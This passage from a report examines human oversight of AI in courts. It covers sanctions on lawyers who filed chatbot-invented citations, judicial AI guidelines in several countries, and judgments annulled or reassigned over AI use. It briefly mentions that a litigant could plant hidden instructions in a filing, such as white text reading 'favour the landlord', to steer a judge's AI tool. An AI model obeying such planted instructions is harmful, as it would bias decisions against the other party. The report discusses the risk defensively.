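An overseer who writes down an answer before seeing the machine's cannot overlook a disagreement. The knee study did not test this method, but its figures suggest how much it could help. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians had been right on their own about 77% of the time, so most of its errors would have shown up as disagreements. The clinicians should not always have kept to their first answers, though, because when only one of the two was right, it was more often the AI. The method also uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, since a judge who reads the whole file first, for example, has little need of a summary.

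**Freedom to override.** The evidence here is mostly from interviews. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Such guidance matters because more freedom can lead to more bad overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 American judges, some of whom made better bail decisions than the algorithm. These judges gave weight to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of whether they would misbehave. Overseers should therefore be free to override without punishment, but it seems reasonable to ask them to explain why they did so. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch,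 who led the mammogram experiment, suggests making users feel accountable for their decisions, though the experiment did not test this.

Explanations of the machine's output, a popular remedy, can make people trust it more without helping them spot its mistakes. In a study reported by RSNA, doctors saw either "local" explanations, which concern the particular case, or "global" ones, which concern how the system reaches its conclusions. When the AI was right, doctors' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

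Another approach is to hide the machine's least reliable answers so that people decide those cases themselves. The knee researchers estimated from existing data that withholding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans would have cut the number of misleading events from 132 to 77 and lost only 27 of the 833 corrections. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding helps when the human performs better than the machine, but not when the machine performs better. An organisation would need to know which is better before trying this.

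### Can experiments predict what an institution will do?

Most of this research leaves out the institutions in which overseers work. The participants in an experiment usually have no colleague to consult, no patient or litigant in front of them, and no appeal to worry about. The knee clinicians looked for only one injury, and the recruiters never met an applicant. Researchers often have little choice. HRD reports that Aylin Caliskan, the senior author on the University of Washington experiment, said real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain.

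The court studies strengthen the objection. If people generally deferred to machines as the inexperienced radiologists did, we would expect the judge in Dane County to have agreed with the recommendations far more often after seeing them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this evidence should ease fears of automation bias. The Parliament Magazine also mentions British child welfare experts who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice.

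Institutions do not always catch a machine's errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a Turkish enforcement office that preferred a language model's rent calculation to undisputed documents. In Michigan, human reviewers let through many false accusations of fraud.

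The reassuring evidence from courts is also limited to risk scores, which add one more piece of information for a judge who would hear the case anyway and has views about bail. A summary replaces some of the reading the judge would need to do to form a view. The judge in Dane County could look at the person's record and disagree with the score. Without opening the file, the judge in the tenant's claim has no reason to doubt a March date. Trials of risk scores therefore provide little evidence about whether judges will catch errors in summaries and drafts.

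Experiments are better at showing how oversight can fail than at predicting how often it will fail in a particular court. The court service would have to measure that rate itself, using old files so that no litigant suffers from a planted error. The test would also need to be fairly large. If judges caught 14 of 20 planted errors (70%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The test should include plenty of correct summaries, because a judge who distrusted every date would catch all the planted errors and still make the court's decisions worse.

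## Lawyers: answering for what they file

Courts require a lawyer to sign each brief, and if something in it turns out to be false, they ask the signer to explain. They rarely test how carefully lawyers check their briefs, although a court service can test how many errors its judges catch.

The best-known early case about AI is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injured passenger's claim against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research. He had no right to appear in the New York federal court hearing the case, so a colleague signed the brief but did not read the cases it cited. At least six of them did not exist, according to Charlotin's online database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers defended them and filed copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers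 and their firm $5,000, both for the original mistake and for defending the cases, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion.

The lawyer who had done the research could not file, and neither that lawyer nor the one with authority to file had checked the research.

### What a signature certifies

US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 is meant to prevent this. A lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, must sign every written motion and similar paper. Whoever presents the paper to the court certifies, to the best of their knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it.

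The rule combines all four ideas in one person. A lawyer's licence gives authority to act for the client in court, and the lawyer has control because they decide whether to file the brief. The reasonable inquiry is a form of oversight, and the certificate makes the lawyer accountable to the court. The lawyer's position is much fairer than that of Uber's safety driver, because a lawyer chooses whether to use the chatbot and can look up a case before filing.

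The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* of June 2026 explains how judges apply the rule. They ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done when signing, so an honest belief that a fake case is real is no defence. The sanction should be the least severe that will deter such conduct. Courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their process, but they must ordinarily find bad faith before using it.

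Rule 11 also encourages early correction. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the paper. This grace period does not apply when the judge raises the problem.

### Competence, candour and supervision

Lawyers also owe professional duties that don't depend on a signature. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association applied its model rules of conduct to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state disciplines its own lawyers. The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do. The duty of candour forbids them to make false statements of law to a court and requires them to correct any they have made. The duty of supervision makes managers responsible for training and for "clear policies" on the use of AI, a phrase the legal data company Vaquill quotes from the opinion.

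The opinion lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task, but a firm would take a risk if it checked citations from a specialised research product less closely than those from a chatbot. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests published in 2025 in which leading legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, even though they looked up real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but a federal appeals court warned in April 2026 that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

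English law reaches much the same result through the duties lawyers owe to the court. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man against a London council had cited five nonexistent cases. In the other, 18 of the 45 cases cited in a claim against a bank did not exist. The client had used AI for the research, and the solicitor had relied on it.

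The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's research, so the solicitor could not blame the client. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure their colleagues comply, and the court warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had. Possible sanctions range from a public reprimand to proceedings for contempt of court. The court considered the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but referred both lawyers to their regulators instead.

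### Four lawyers removed from one case

The Mississippi order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* shows what happens when several people sign and each leaves the checking to someone else. A Louisiana lawyer sued the city over unpaid legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer, who needed the court's permission to appear, and a local lawyer, who had to sponsor the request. Under the court's rules, the local lawyer remains responsible to the client and for the conduct of the case.

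Both out-of-state lawyers filed briefs with citations that AI had invented. Judge Sharion Aycock's court discovered this when it could not find the cases.

| Lawyer | What they checked | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's out-of-state lawyer | Nothing in the AI's draft | $2,500 fine, two-year ban from the court, course on AI |
| Plaintiff's local lawyer | Discussed the arguments but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |
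| City's out-of-state lawyer | Nothing in the AI's research | $3,500 fine, two-year ban from the court |
| City's local lawyer | Did not see the briefs before filing | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |

All four lawyers had authority to sign, and all broke Rule 11. The two local lawyers did not use AI and did not know that their colleagues had. This did not excuse them because, as Aycock wrote, quoting an Oklahoma judge, the duty cannot be "outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel". The city's local lawyer had let his colleague add his signature to earlier papers he had not read. Aycock found that the local lawyers were careless and that the two drafters acted in bad faith, and referred all four for disciplinary proceedings.

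The city's out-of-state lawyer was a partner at a firm that required its lawyers to verify AI output, and the court treated her failure to follow that policy as evidence of bad faith. A written policy can therefore help a court assess the conduct of a lawyer who ignored it, even if it did not prevent the error.

She also argued that her statements of law were correct, even though the cases cited for them were fake. Rule 11 refers to legal contentions, not citations, which gives her argument some support. But a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case cannot have read it, so she has not made a reasonable inquiry. Aycock agreed with an Alabama court that being right in this way is "a stroke of pure luck". If judges reduced sanctions whenever the stated law turned out to be correct, lawyers who already felt sure of the law would have less reason to check.

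The clients suffered too. Aycock cancelled the trial and gave both sides 60 days to find new lawyers. The plaintiff's claim would end if he neither found one nor chose to represent himself. Yet Aycock had accused neither client of wrongdoing, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case*.

### Explaining the mistake

Aycock began with an order to show cause, which required the lawyers to explain why she should not punish them. The procedure closely matches Bovens's definition of accountability.

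Courts outside the United States have made similar demands. Fernández's *Argentine courts analyze AI use in legal documents* reports that an appeal court in Rosario asked a lawyer to explain false citations, and the lawyer admitted using AI. Another Argentine court inferred the use of AI from the style of the filings, without asking for an explanation. Style is weaker evidence than an admission, since people can write like chatbots.

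A frank explanation can reduce the sanction. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that on 3 June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*. The suspension lasted six months, and each lawyer also paid $2,500. According to Vaquill, the court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief. The prospect of leniency encourages lawyers to tell the truth after they are caught more than it encourages them to check their filings beforehand.

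### Can a paralegal do the checking?

In July 2026, in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeal court considered a lawyer's brief that contained fictitious quotations. The lawyer had used AI to add quotations to the brief during recesses in another trial, and had asked his paralegal to verify them. She thought he had already done so, and nobody checked them before the brief was filed. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, published long extracts from the ruling in the magazine Reason.

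The court held that the plan would have been wrong even if it had worked. The state bar's guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output before filing, and an earlier California case, *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), requires lawyers to read the authorities they cite. The lawyer was the only person with authority to file the brief, and the court ordered only him to pay $1,500. After the other side noticed some of the errors, he took more than three months to withdraw them.

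The lawyer's plan is arguably reasonable, since a paralegal with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists and contains the quoted words, perhaps more reliably than a lawyer between hearings. But someone must also decide whether the case supports the argument, which takes legal judgement. In *Del Biaggio*, the quotations matched exactly what the lawyer in that case wanted to prove, and one supposedly came from the California Supreme Court. He had researched the same question in the lower court and found nothing like them. The appeal court called this a red flag, and he was much better placed than a paralegal to notice it. The ruling does not stop a paralegal from checking as well.

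### Why the fake citations keep coming

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called it naive to have expected in 2023 that publicity about *Mata* would help "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Charlotin's database held 709 cases on 24 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *California Appellate Courts Remind Practioners To Avoid Citing AI Hallucinations*. It held 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, 2,184 on 10 October. It grew by about five cases a day in both periods.

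The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many ended without a sanction. Most of the people involved were lawyers or litigants, but *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes how judges' own orders have also contained fabricated citations.

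A steady five cases a day does not prove that sanctions have failed. If lawyers and litigants used AI for many more briefs in October than in January, the share of those briefs with fake citations may have fallen. Nobody knows that share, because nobody counts AI-assisted briefs without errors or errors that courts miss. But sanctions have clearly not stopped lawyers from filing fake citations. Vaquill counted 207 US decisions involving lawyers from 2025 and 361 from 2026 by mid-October. Even a personal warning may not be enough to stop a lawyer from doing it again. After apologising to Aycock in January 2026, the plaintiff's out-of-state lawyer in Mississippi filed two documents with AI-invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court in March.

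**Low detection** is one likely reason. In *Noland*, most of the quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and the opposing lawyer noticed none of them. He told the Daily Journal (*State court of appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations*) that he had been too busy with his own briefs and "never thought to check his cites". In the Mississippi case, too, it was the court that found the fake cases.

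The less often anyone notices fake citations, the larger a sanction must be to make checking worthwhile. As a rough calculation, suppose that checking a brief costs a lawyer $900 in time, one unchecked brief in five contains a fake citation, and someone notices half of these. A lawyer who skips the check then faces a sanction one time in ten (0.2 × 0.5), so the sanction would have to exceed $9,000 to make checking cheaper. If someone noticed every fake, it would have to exceed only $4,500. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 among the US decisions in which a lawyer had to pay. The calculation leaves out lost clients and suspension, which can cost a lawyer far more than a fine, and it assumes that lawyers weigh these risks in advance, when many probably just trust the tool.

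Opposing lawyers would look for fakes more often if they were paid for finding them. The court in *Noland* awarded the opposing lawyer nothing because he had missed the fakes. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. But in *Del Biaggio*, the $1,500 went to the court even though the opponents had raised the problem.

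Fines do not give lawyers more time or better databases. Time pressure affects both drafting and checking, as the lawyer who worked during trial recesses found. The lawyers in *Mata* had a research subscription that gave them limited access to federal cases.

**People without lawyers** account for 885 of the 1,492 US decisions that Vaquill counted, about 59%. They have authority to run their own cases, and Rule 11 applies to them too. But many cannot tell a sound precedent from an irrelevant one, and they have no law licence to lose. Courts treat them unevenly. In June 2023 a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint because of fabricated citations and awarded costs to the other side. In *Allen v. Amazon* (2025), a Texas court only warned a self-represented plaintiff who had broken a local rule on disclosing AI use (*AI Sanction Cases Archive*, 2025).

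According to Charlotin in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), some lawyers who file fake citations still win because they were right on the merits. Making the client lose a good claim over the lawyer's citations would be harsh, but if the client wins, the lawyer may lose little more than the fine and some credibility.

### Declarations and certificates

Some courts have responded by requiring lawyers to declare whether they used AI, so that the judge and the opponent know which briefs to check more carefully. But as AI becomes part of ordinary research and writing software, nearly every brief may carry a declaration, which will then no longer help identify the risky ones. A declaration also doesn't show that anyone has checked the brief.

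A certificate that the authorities are real is more useful because it covers mistakes by people as well as by software, and a court can easily prove it false. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The objection is that a signature under Rule 11 already implies this, so a lawyer who signs without reading will probably certify without reading too. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certification rule for all lawyers and decided against it. In *LNU*, the Ninth Circuit required certification only from the firm that had misused AI, for two years.

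Courts could instead ask lawyers to attach a copy of each case they cite. This would have stopped many of the careless lawyers, but the lawyers in *Mata* filed invented copies. A link to an official database would be harder to fake. Courts could also run every brief through an automatic reference checker, such as the one Charlotin has built. Someone would still have to look up the citations the checker flagged, since such tools raise false alarms.

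### The English proposals

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, has rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use. It published its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), in February and its final report, with 15 recommendations, in October. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, lawyers would not have to name their AI tools or declare AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's case) or other advocacy documents. They would remain responsible for these documents under their existing professional duties.

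Witnesses would face stricter rules. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that people who testify about what happened would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Expert witnesses could use AI in this way but would have to disclose enough for the other side to test their evidence. Stricter rules for witnesses of fact make sense because anyone can look up a cited case, but there is no record of what a witness remembers, so a court may be unable to tell whether software has changed their account.

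Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) reports that most respondents to the consultation thought existing duties were sufficient for lawyers' own drafting. Weightmans is a law firm that responded, and law firms have an interest in avoiding extra paperwork. Still, the council's position is consistent with *Ayinde*, where the lawyers had broken existing duties.

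The recommendations will not bind anyone until the Civil Procedure Rule Committee turns them into a practice direction, an official supplement to the court rules. The council wants the direction to explain lawyers' duty to verify and the sanctions for misuse. It also asks for urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers, whom its original terms of reference left out. Guidance could warn them about invented cases, though they would still lack a lawyer's training.

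### Should the company that made the tool pay?

Rule 11 covers people who present papers to the court, so a judge cannot use it to fine the company whose software invented a case. Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, might apply to that company. The State Bar of California's *Panel 2 Written Materials* refer lawyers to an article that treats *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* as a product liability case. *Lawyers using AI* (Pratt, 2026) discusses a draft statement on liability for AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how existing law applies to new technology.

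The best argument for holding the company liable is that it can reduce hallucinations for all its customers at once, while each lawyer can only check one brief at a time. If the company pays nothing for hallucinations, it has less reason to spend money on reducing them.

However, a claimant would have to prove which tool caused the error, and the database lists no tool for most of the US decisions involving lawyers that Vaquill counted. The company could also argue that the lawyer caused the harm by filing the brief without reading it. And if lawyers could pass their fines on to the company, they would have less reason to check what they file.

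These objections are strongest when a lawyer used a general chatbot that warns it can make mistakes. They are weaker if the company promised verified citations, or if it sold legal help to people who could not check it. Even then, the company's liability for selling a faulty tool need not reduce the lawyer's duty to the court to read the cases before signing a brief.

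## Judges: a power to decide that courts say cannot be delegated

Judges, like lawyers, sign documents that software has helped to produce. But a judge who signs a judgment can take away a person's money or freedom, whereas a lawyer's brief is only a request to the court.

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge had a report with scores from COMPAS, the tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. He cited the high scores, among other reasons, when he refused probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores, because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, and that the use of a tool built on group data denied him an individual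 sentence.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), whose reasoning Green finds circular, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the risk scores had not determined it. The court also held that when judges use such scores, the report must warn them about the tool's limits, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. A higher court can then read those reasons and decide whether they are enough. Generative AI weakens this safeguard because it can write those reasons too.

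### Why judging is the strictest case

British ministers can act through their officials, and some statutes treat a computer's output as an official's decision. Judges have much less freedom to delegate. The law assigns each case to a particular court, and only that court's judges may decide it. Latin American lawyers call this the right to the "natural judge". Giammalva Bonfigli (2026), in *Copiar y pegar*, traces it to Article 18 of Argentina's constitution, which forbids the state to take a person away from the judges whom the law designated before the events of the case. The same article bans trial by special commission, so its drafters were probably worried about governments picking friendly tribunals. Courts now also cite the principle against delegating decisions to software.

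Judges must also give reasons that connect the evidence and the law to the result. The tenant can read them, see that the compensation starts in March, and point to the letter from January.

A higher court usually reviews these reasons. Appeal judges rarely question the first judge in person. They read the judgment and the file, so the written reasons have to serve as the judge's whole explanation. If a tool wrote the reasons and the judge never checked them, the explanation the appeal court examines is not the judge's.

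An opponent or the judge can catch a lawyer's false citation before it affects the result, but once a judge has issued a judgment with a false statement in it, the error stays there unless somebody appeals in time.

### Where the rules separate help from decision

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ), which governs the country's judges, issued an instruction on AI on 28 January 2026, summarised in apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026). Under the instruction, AI may support a judge but may not decide cases, evaluate evidence, or interpret and apply the law on its own. A judge may include AI-generated text in a judgment only after validating it critically, completely and personally. Judges may use only the tools that the CGPJ or the justice administrations provide, and may not enter judicial data into any others.

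Quebec's courts went further on 4 September 2026, some months after La Presse reported that a judgment there cited nonexistent cases. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the heads of four courts barred judges from using AI to reason about the law, analyse facts, weigh evidence or draft any part of their reasons. A judge may ask AI for a strictly descriptive summary of who said what, and in what order, because anyone can check that against the source, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible.

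Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who researches the design of public-sector law and policy, agrees that judges must do the judging but considers this line unworkable. He told Canadian Lawyer that it ignores AI's strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies. The guidelines also bar judges from giving AI tools their notes on current cases, anything that might be confidential, or documents from the parties that no one has verified. Those documents may contain hidden instructions to the software. A litigant could type "favour the landlord" in white letters on a white page. But the guidelines do not explain how to verify a document, and Shniger sees little left for judges to use AI for beyond mechanical corrections.

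The heads of Quebec's courts had a reason to be strict, since none of their courts has an authorised, secure AI tool yet. But the line they drew doesn't match the risk. In the tenant's claim, the wrong date was in a purely descriptive summary, which the guidelines would allow in principle. A tool that compared the summary with the file and flagged the January letter would have been more useful, but closer to analysing facts.

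In England and Wales, the position statement of October 2026 guides the senior judges and officials who choose, test and review AI tools. It describes the judiciary's approach as "cautious but positive". The rules for daily work are in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which also covers clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. According to *AI and the Judiciary*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the guidance says AI may help to summarise long texts and do administrative work, but judges should not rely on it for legal research or analysis. *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025), on the UK Human Rights Blog, reports that Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, emphasised judges' "personal responsibility" for all material produced in their name.

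UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts worldwide in December 2025. *Entre algoritmos justicia*, an Argentine law article, treats them as a global framework and discusses them under headings including fair trial, the right to challenge a decision, and human control. Global guidelines cannot settle which programs a judge in Montreal may use, so local rules matter more from day to day.

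The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), a set of rules from a province in Argentine Patagonia, soon became the subject of a court case. The table lists them with the other local rules.

| Rules | What AI may do | What AI may not do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chubut, April 2025 | Help draft documents and summarise information | Make decisions or replace professional judgement | Trained staff review all output; secure platforms and anonymised data |
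| Spain, January 2026 | Supply text for a judgment | Decide, assess evidence or apply the law on its own | The judge validates all of it; official tools only |
| Quebec, September 2026 | Summarise who said what, and in what order | Assess relevance, weigh evidence or draft reasons | No confidential material |
| England and Wales, 2025 and 2026 | Summarise texts and help with administration | Replace judicial decision-making | Strict safeguards and testing; the judge is personally responsible |

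Suppose a judge has decided that a witness is unreliable and asks a chatbot to turn rough notes into three clear paragraphs. Spain would allow this with an official tool if the judge validated every word. Quebec would forbid it no matter how carefully the judge checked the paragraphs, because they are part of the reasons for judgment. Quebec's rule is simpler, but a reader of the finished judgment usually can't tell whether the judge followed either rule.

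### "Ready to copy and paste"

In June 2025 Carlos Rogelio Richeri, a criminal judge in Esquel, Chubut, convicted Raúl Amelio Payalef of *robo simple*, theft involving force. Someone had broken into a flat through a window in November 2023. The main evidence was footage from nearby security cameras and a report by an expert who had compared the footage with photographs of Payalef, his clothes and his car. Payalef's lawyer argued that both were invalid and that his client had been at work elsewhere. Richeri rejected these arguments and sentenced Payalef to two and a half years in prison.

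On appeal, three judges noticed a line that the defence had not complained about. It appeared just above part IV of the judgment, where Richeri ruled on the disputed evidence. AI Incident Database's *Justice overturned* (2025) gives it in translation as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction in October 2025 (*Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*). Judge Carina Estefanía wrote in the lead opinion that Richeri had used generative AI on a central question and kept no record of the tool or his instructions, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. Richeri had signed the judgment with the chatbot's remark still in it, so his supervision was absent or deficient. The text also contained the names of people involved in the trial, which suggested that he had ignored the rule on anonymising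 data.

Estefanía also found a fault in the reasoning itself. Part IV accepted the evidence for an evaluation that Richeri said he had "developed in the following pages", as if he had weighed the evidence before deciding whether he could use it. She thought he had probably delegated the decision. The province's procedural code invalidates a judge's acts if the judge delegates judicial functions to subordinates. The court ordered a new trial before a different judge and referred Richeri's conduct to the province's highest court.

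The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court agreed that a judge cannot delegate the power to decide and that human control must be real, critical and complete before the judge issues a decision. But it treated the AI directives as professional duties, and breaching them does not automatically invalidate a judgment. Under the procedural code, annulment requires a substantial violation of a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party.

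According to the highest court, an appeal court reviews the reasons in the judgment, not how the judge arrived at them. Deliberation is secret, and judges do not have to account for the materials they used or discarded, because that would threaten their independence. Nobody could reconstruct how Richeri wrote the judgment, but that did not prove that software had decided in his place. The reversal did not itself confirm the conviction, because a new panel still had to consider the defence's original arguments about the evidence and the sentence.

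The reversal is persuasive about records, because no one can reconstruct how most judgments came about, including those that clerks drafted, and it would be absurd to annul them all. The word "re-edited" also suggests that the chatbot was revising an earlier version, which Richeri may have written himself.

The ruling is weaker on supervision. The court discussed the leftover line mainly as a sign that Richeri had used a tool. But the line is also evidence that he did not read his own judgment carefully, and the court did not explain why this was not enough to show that he had failed to exercise the control it had just called essential. The new panel could still examine the stated reasons, because the defence had challenged the same evidence in its appeal.

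Estefanía admitted that her court would never have discovered the use of AI without the stray line. Giammalva Bonfigli concludes that a judge could delegate just as much and escape notice by deleting the traces.

### A judge who published the chatbot's answers

A Colombian judge openly disclosed using ChatGPT in a case where a mother had asked the courts to exempt her autistic son from payments for his therapy. The judge ruled in the boy's favour on appeal and ended the judgment with a list of questions to ChatGPT about the rights of autistic children in the health system, along with its answers.

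Colombia's Constitutional Court chose to review the case because the judge had used ChatGPT, and in ruling T-323 of 2024 it let that use stand. The judge told the court he had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching his decision, according to Giammalva Bonfigli, who compares the ruling with the Esquel annulment. The court accepted this and found that he had not delegated the decision. It also warned that ChatGPT invents laws and judgments, that its answers are not a source of law, and that a decision without a human judge's own assessment would be invalid.

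It is reasonable to ask whether a judge reached a decision before consulting AI, but only the judge knows. If deciding first makes the use of AI lawful, every judge has a reason to claim to have done so. The ruling also resembles *Loomis*, since both courts accepted a tool on the understanding that it had not determined the result. A judge may be in breach for consulting a chatbot with an open mind, yet gains little from using one merely to confirm a settled view.

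Publishing the chatbot's answers was more valuable than the judge's account of the timing, because the health insurer could read the answers and dispute any that were wrong. Payalef had no such opportunity with Richeri's judgment. But openness does not prove that a judge thought independently, because a judge who is honest about using a chatbot may still have followed it.

### Orders that named people who may not exist

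A US appeal court took a case away from Henry Wingate, a federal judge whose orders contained fabrications. In June 2025, teachers, students and others challenged a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Wingate temporarily blocked the law on 20 July. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it. It also cited statements by four people who, in the appeal court's words, "may not even exist".

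The state pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate's court replaced the order in the public record with a corrected version bearing the old date. It described the mistakes as clerical and refused to restore the original. The corrected version still cited a school case that no court had ever decided. In August, the US District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's longer *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) blocked the law while the case continued because the law conflicted with the right to free speech.

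Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and that the draft had reached the docket by mistake without the usual review in his chambers. Robinson reports that Wingate called the cause "a lapse in human oversight".

When the case reached the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that invented citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. That question reverses the burden in *Loomis* and T-323, where the higher courts were willing to believe that the tool had not decided the case.

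On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the chief district judge to assign the case to someone else. In his opinion, Judge Jerry Smith cited "extraordinarily grave errors", including the invented parties, facts and quotations, and found that Wingate had also misread Supreme Court precedent. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the panel found the case met both of the circuit's tests for reassignment, a power the court rarely uses. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. A third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the paragraph that vacated the injunction and reassigned the case.

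It is therefore hard to know whether the AI errors alone would have been enough. The panel did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and it imposed no sanction on Wingate. The plaintiffs suffered the immediate harm, because the state could again enforce the law against their schools.

The Fifth Circuit and Chubut's highest court reached opposite results, but their approaches are compatible. A judgment that relies on nonexistent people fails even if an appeal court looks only at the stated reasons. The Fifth Circuit also needed the original order to see what had gone wrong, and Smith called the panel "lucky" that the state had filed a copy. As in Esquel, the appeal court learned what had happened partly by accident.

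### Annulling a judgment or disciplining a judge

In Spain the question so far has been whether to punish a provincial court judge who used ChatGPT to draft a judgment. The judge uploaded all the papers in the case, drafted the judgment by asking ChatGPT questions, and forgot to delete the questions. Ricardo Gonzalo Conde, the official who brings disciplinary cases against judges, argued that the judgment only appeared to give reasons and that the judge had evaded the duty to judge. He proposed a 15-day suspension and a fine of €501. The prosecution service wanted the disciplinary case dismissed because it saw no disciplinary offence. The CGPJ's disciplinary commission had yet to decide in mid-May 2026, when apd.cat described the dispute.

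The table compares how courts and officials have described the fault in these cases.

| Case | Did the judge give up authority? | Did the judge verify the text? | Were there adequate reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esquel, appeal court | Probably | Not properly | No, because nobody could trace them |
| Esquel, highest court | Not proved | A professional duty, but a breach alone doesn't annul | Open to review on appeal |
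| Colombia | No, the judge had decided first | The court stressed the duty to do so | The ruling stood, with ChatGPT's answers attached |
| Mississippi | Smith hinted at it | The first draft skipped review | No, they relied on fabrications |
| Spain, according to Conde | Yes | The leftover questions suggest not | Only in appearance |

Verification is the most consistent problem. It is much harder to prove that a judge gave up the authority to decide, because that depends on what the judge was thinking. Missing reasons are rare now that software can produce pages of them on request. If the reasons are false, a higher court can establish that from the file without knowing who or what wrote them.

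Annulment and discipline also affect different people. A new trial takes the parties' time and money and sometimes makes victims testify again, while a fine or suspension falls on the judge who broke the rule. It therefore makes sense to let a sound result stand and deal with the judge separately. This happened in South Africa, where an acting judge's result stood but the judge faced referral for investigation. In Chubut, too, the referral of Richeri's conduct survived the reversal, according to Giammalva Bonfigli. This does little to reassure a defendant who suspects that nobody read his case, and the appeal court should at least check the reasons with particular care.

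### The case for letting AI do more

Some researchers have asked whether a machine might judge better. For *Judge AI* (2025), law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a fictional war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The human judges responded to the defendant's character and paid little attention to precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, and instructions designed to make it behave more like the human judges did not work.

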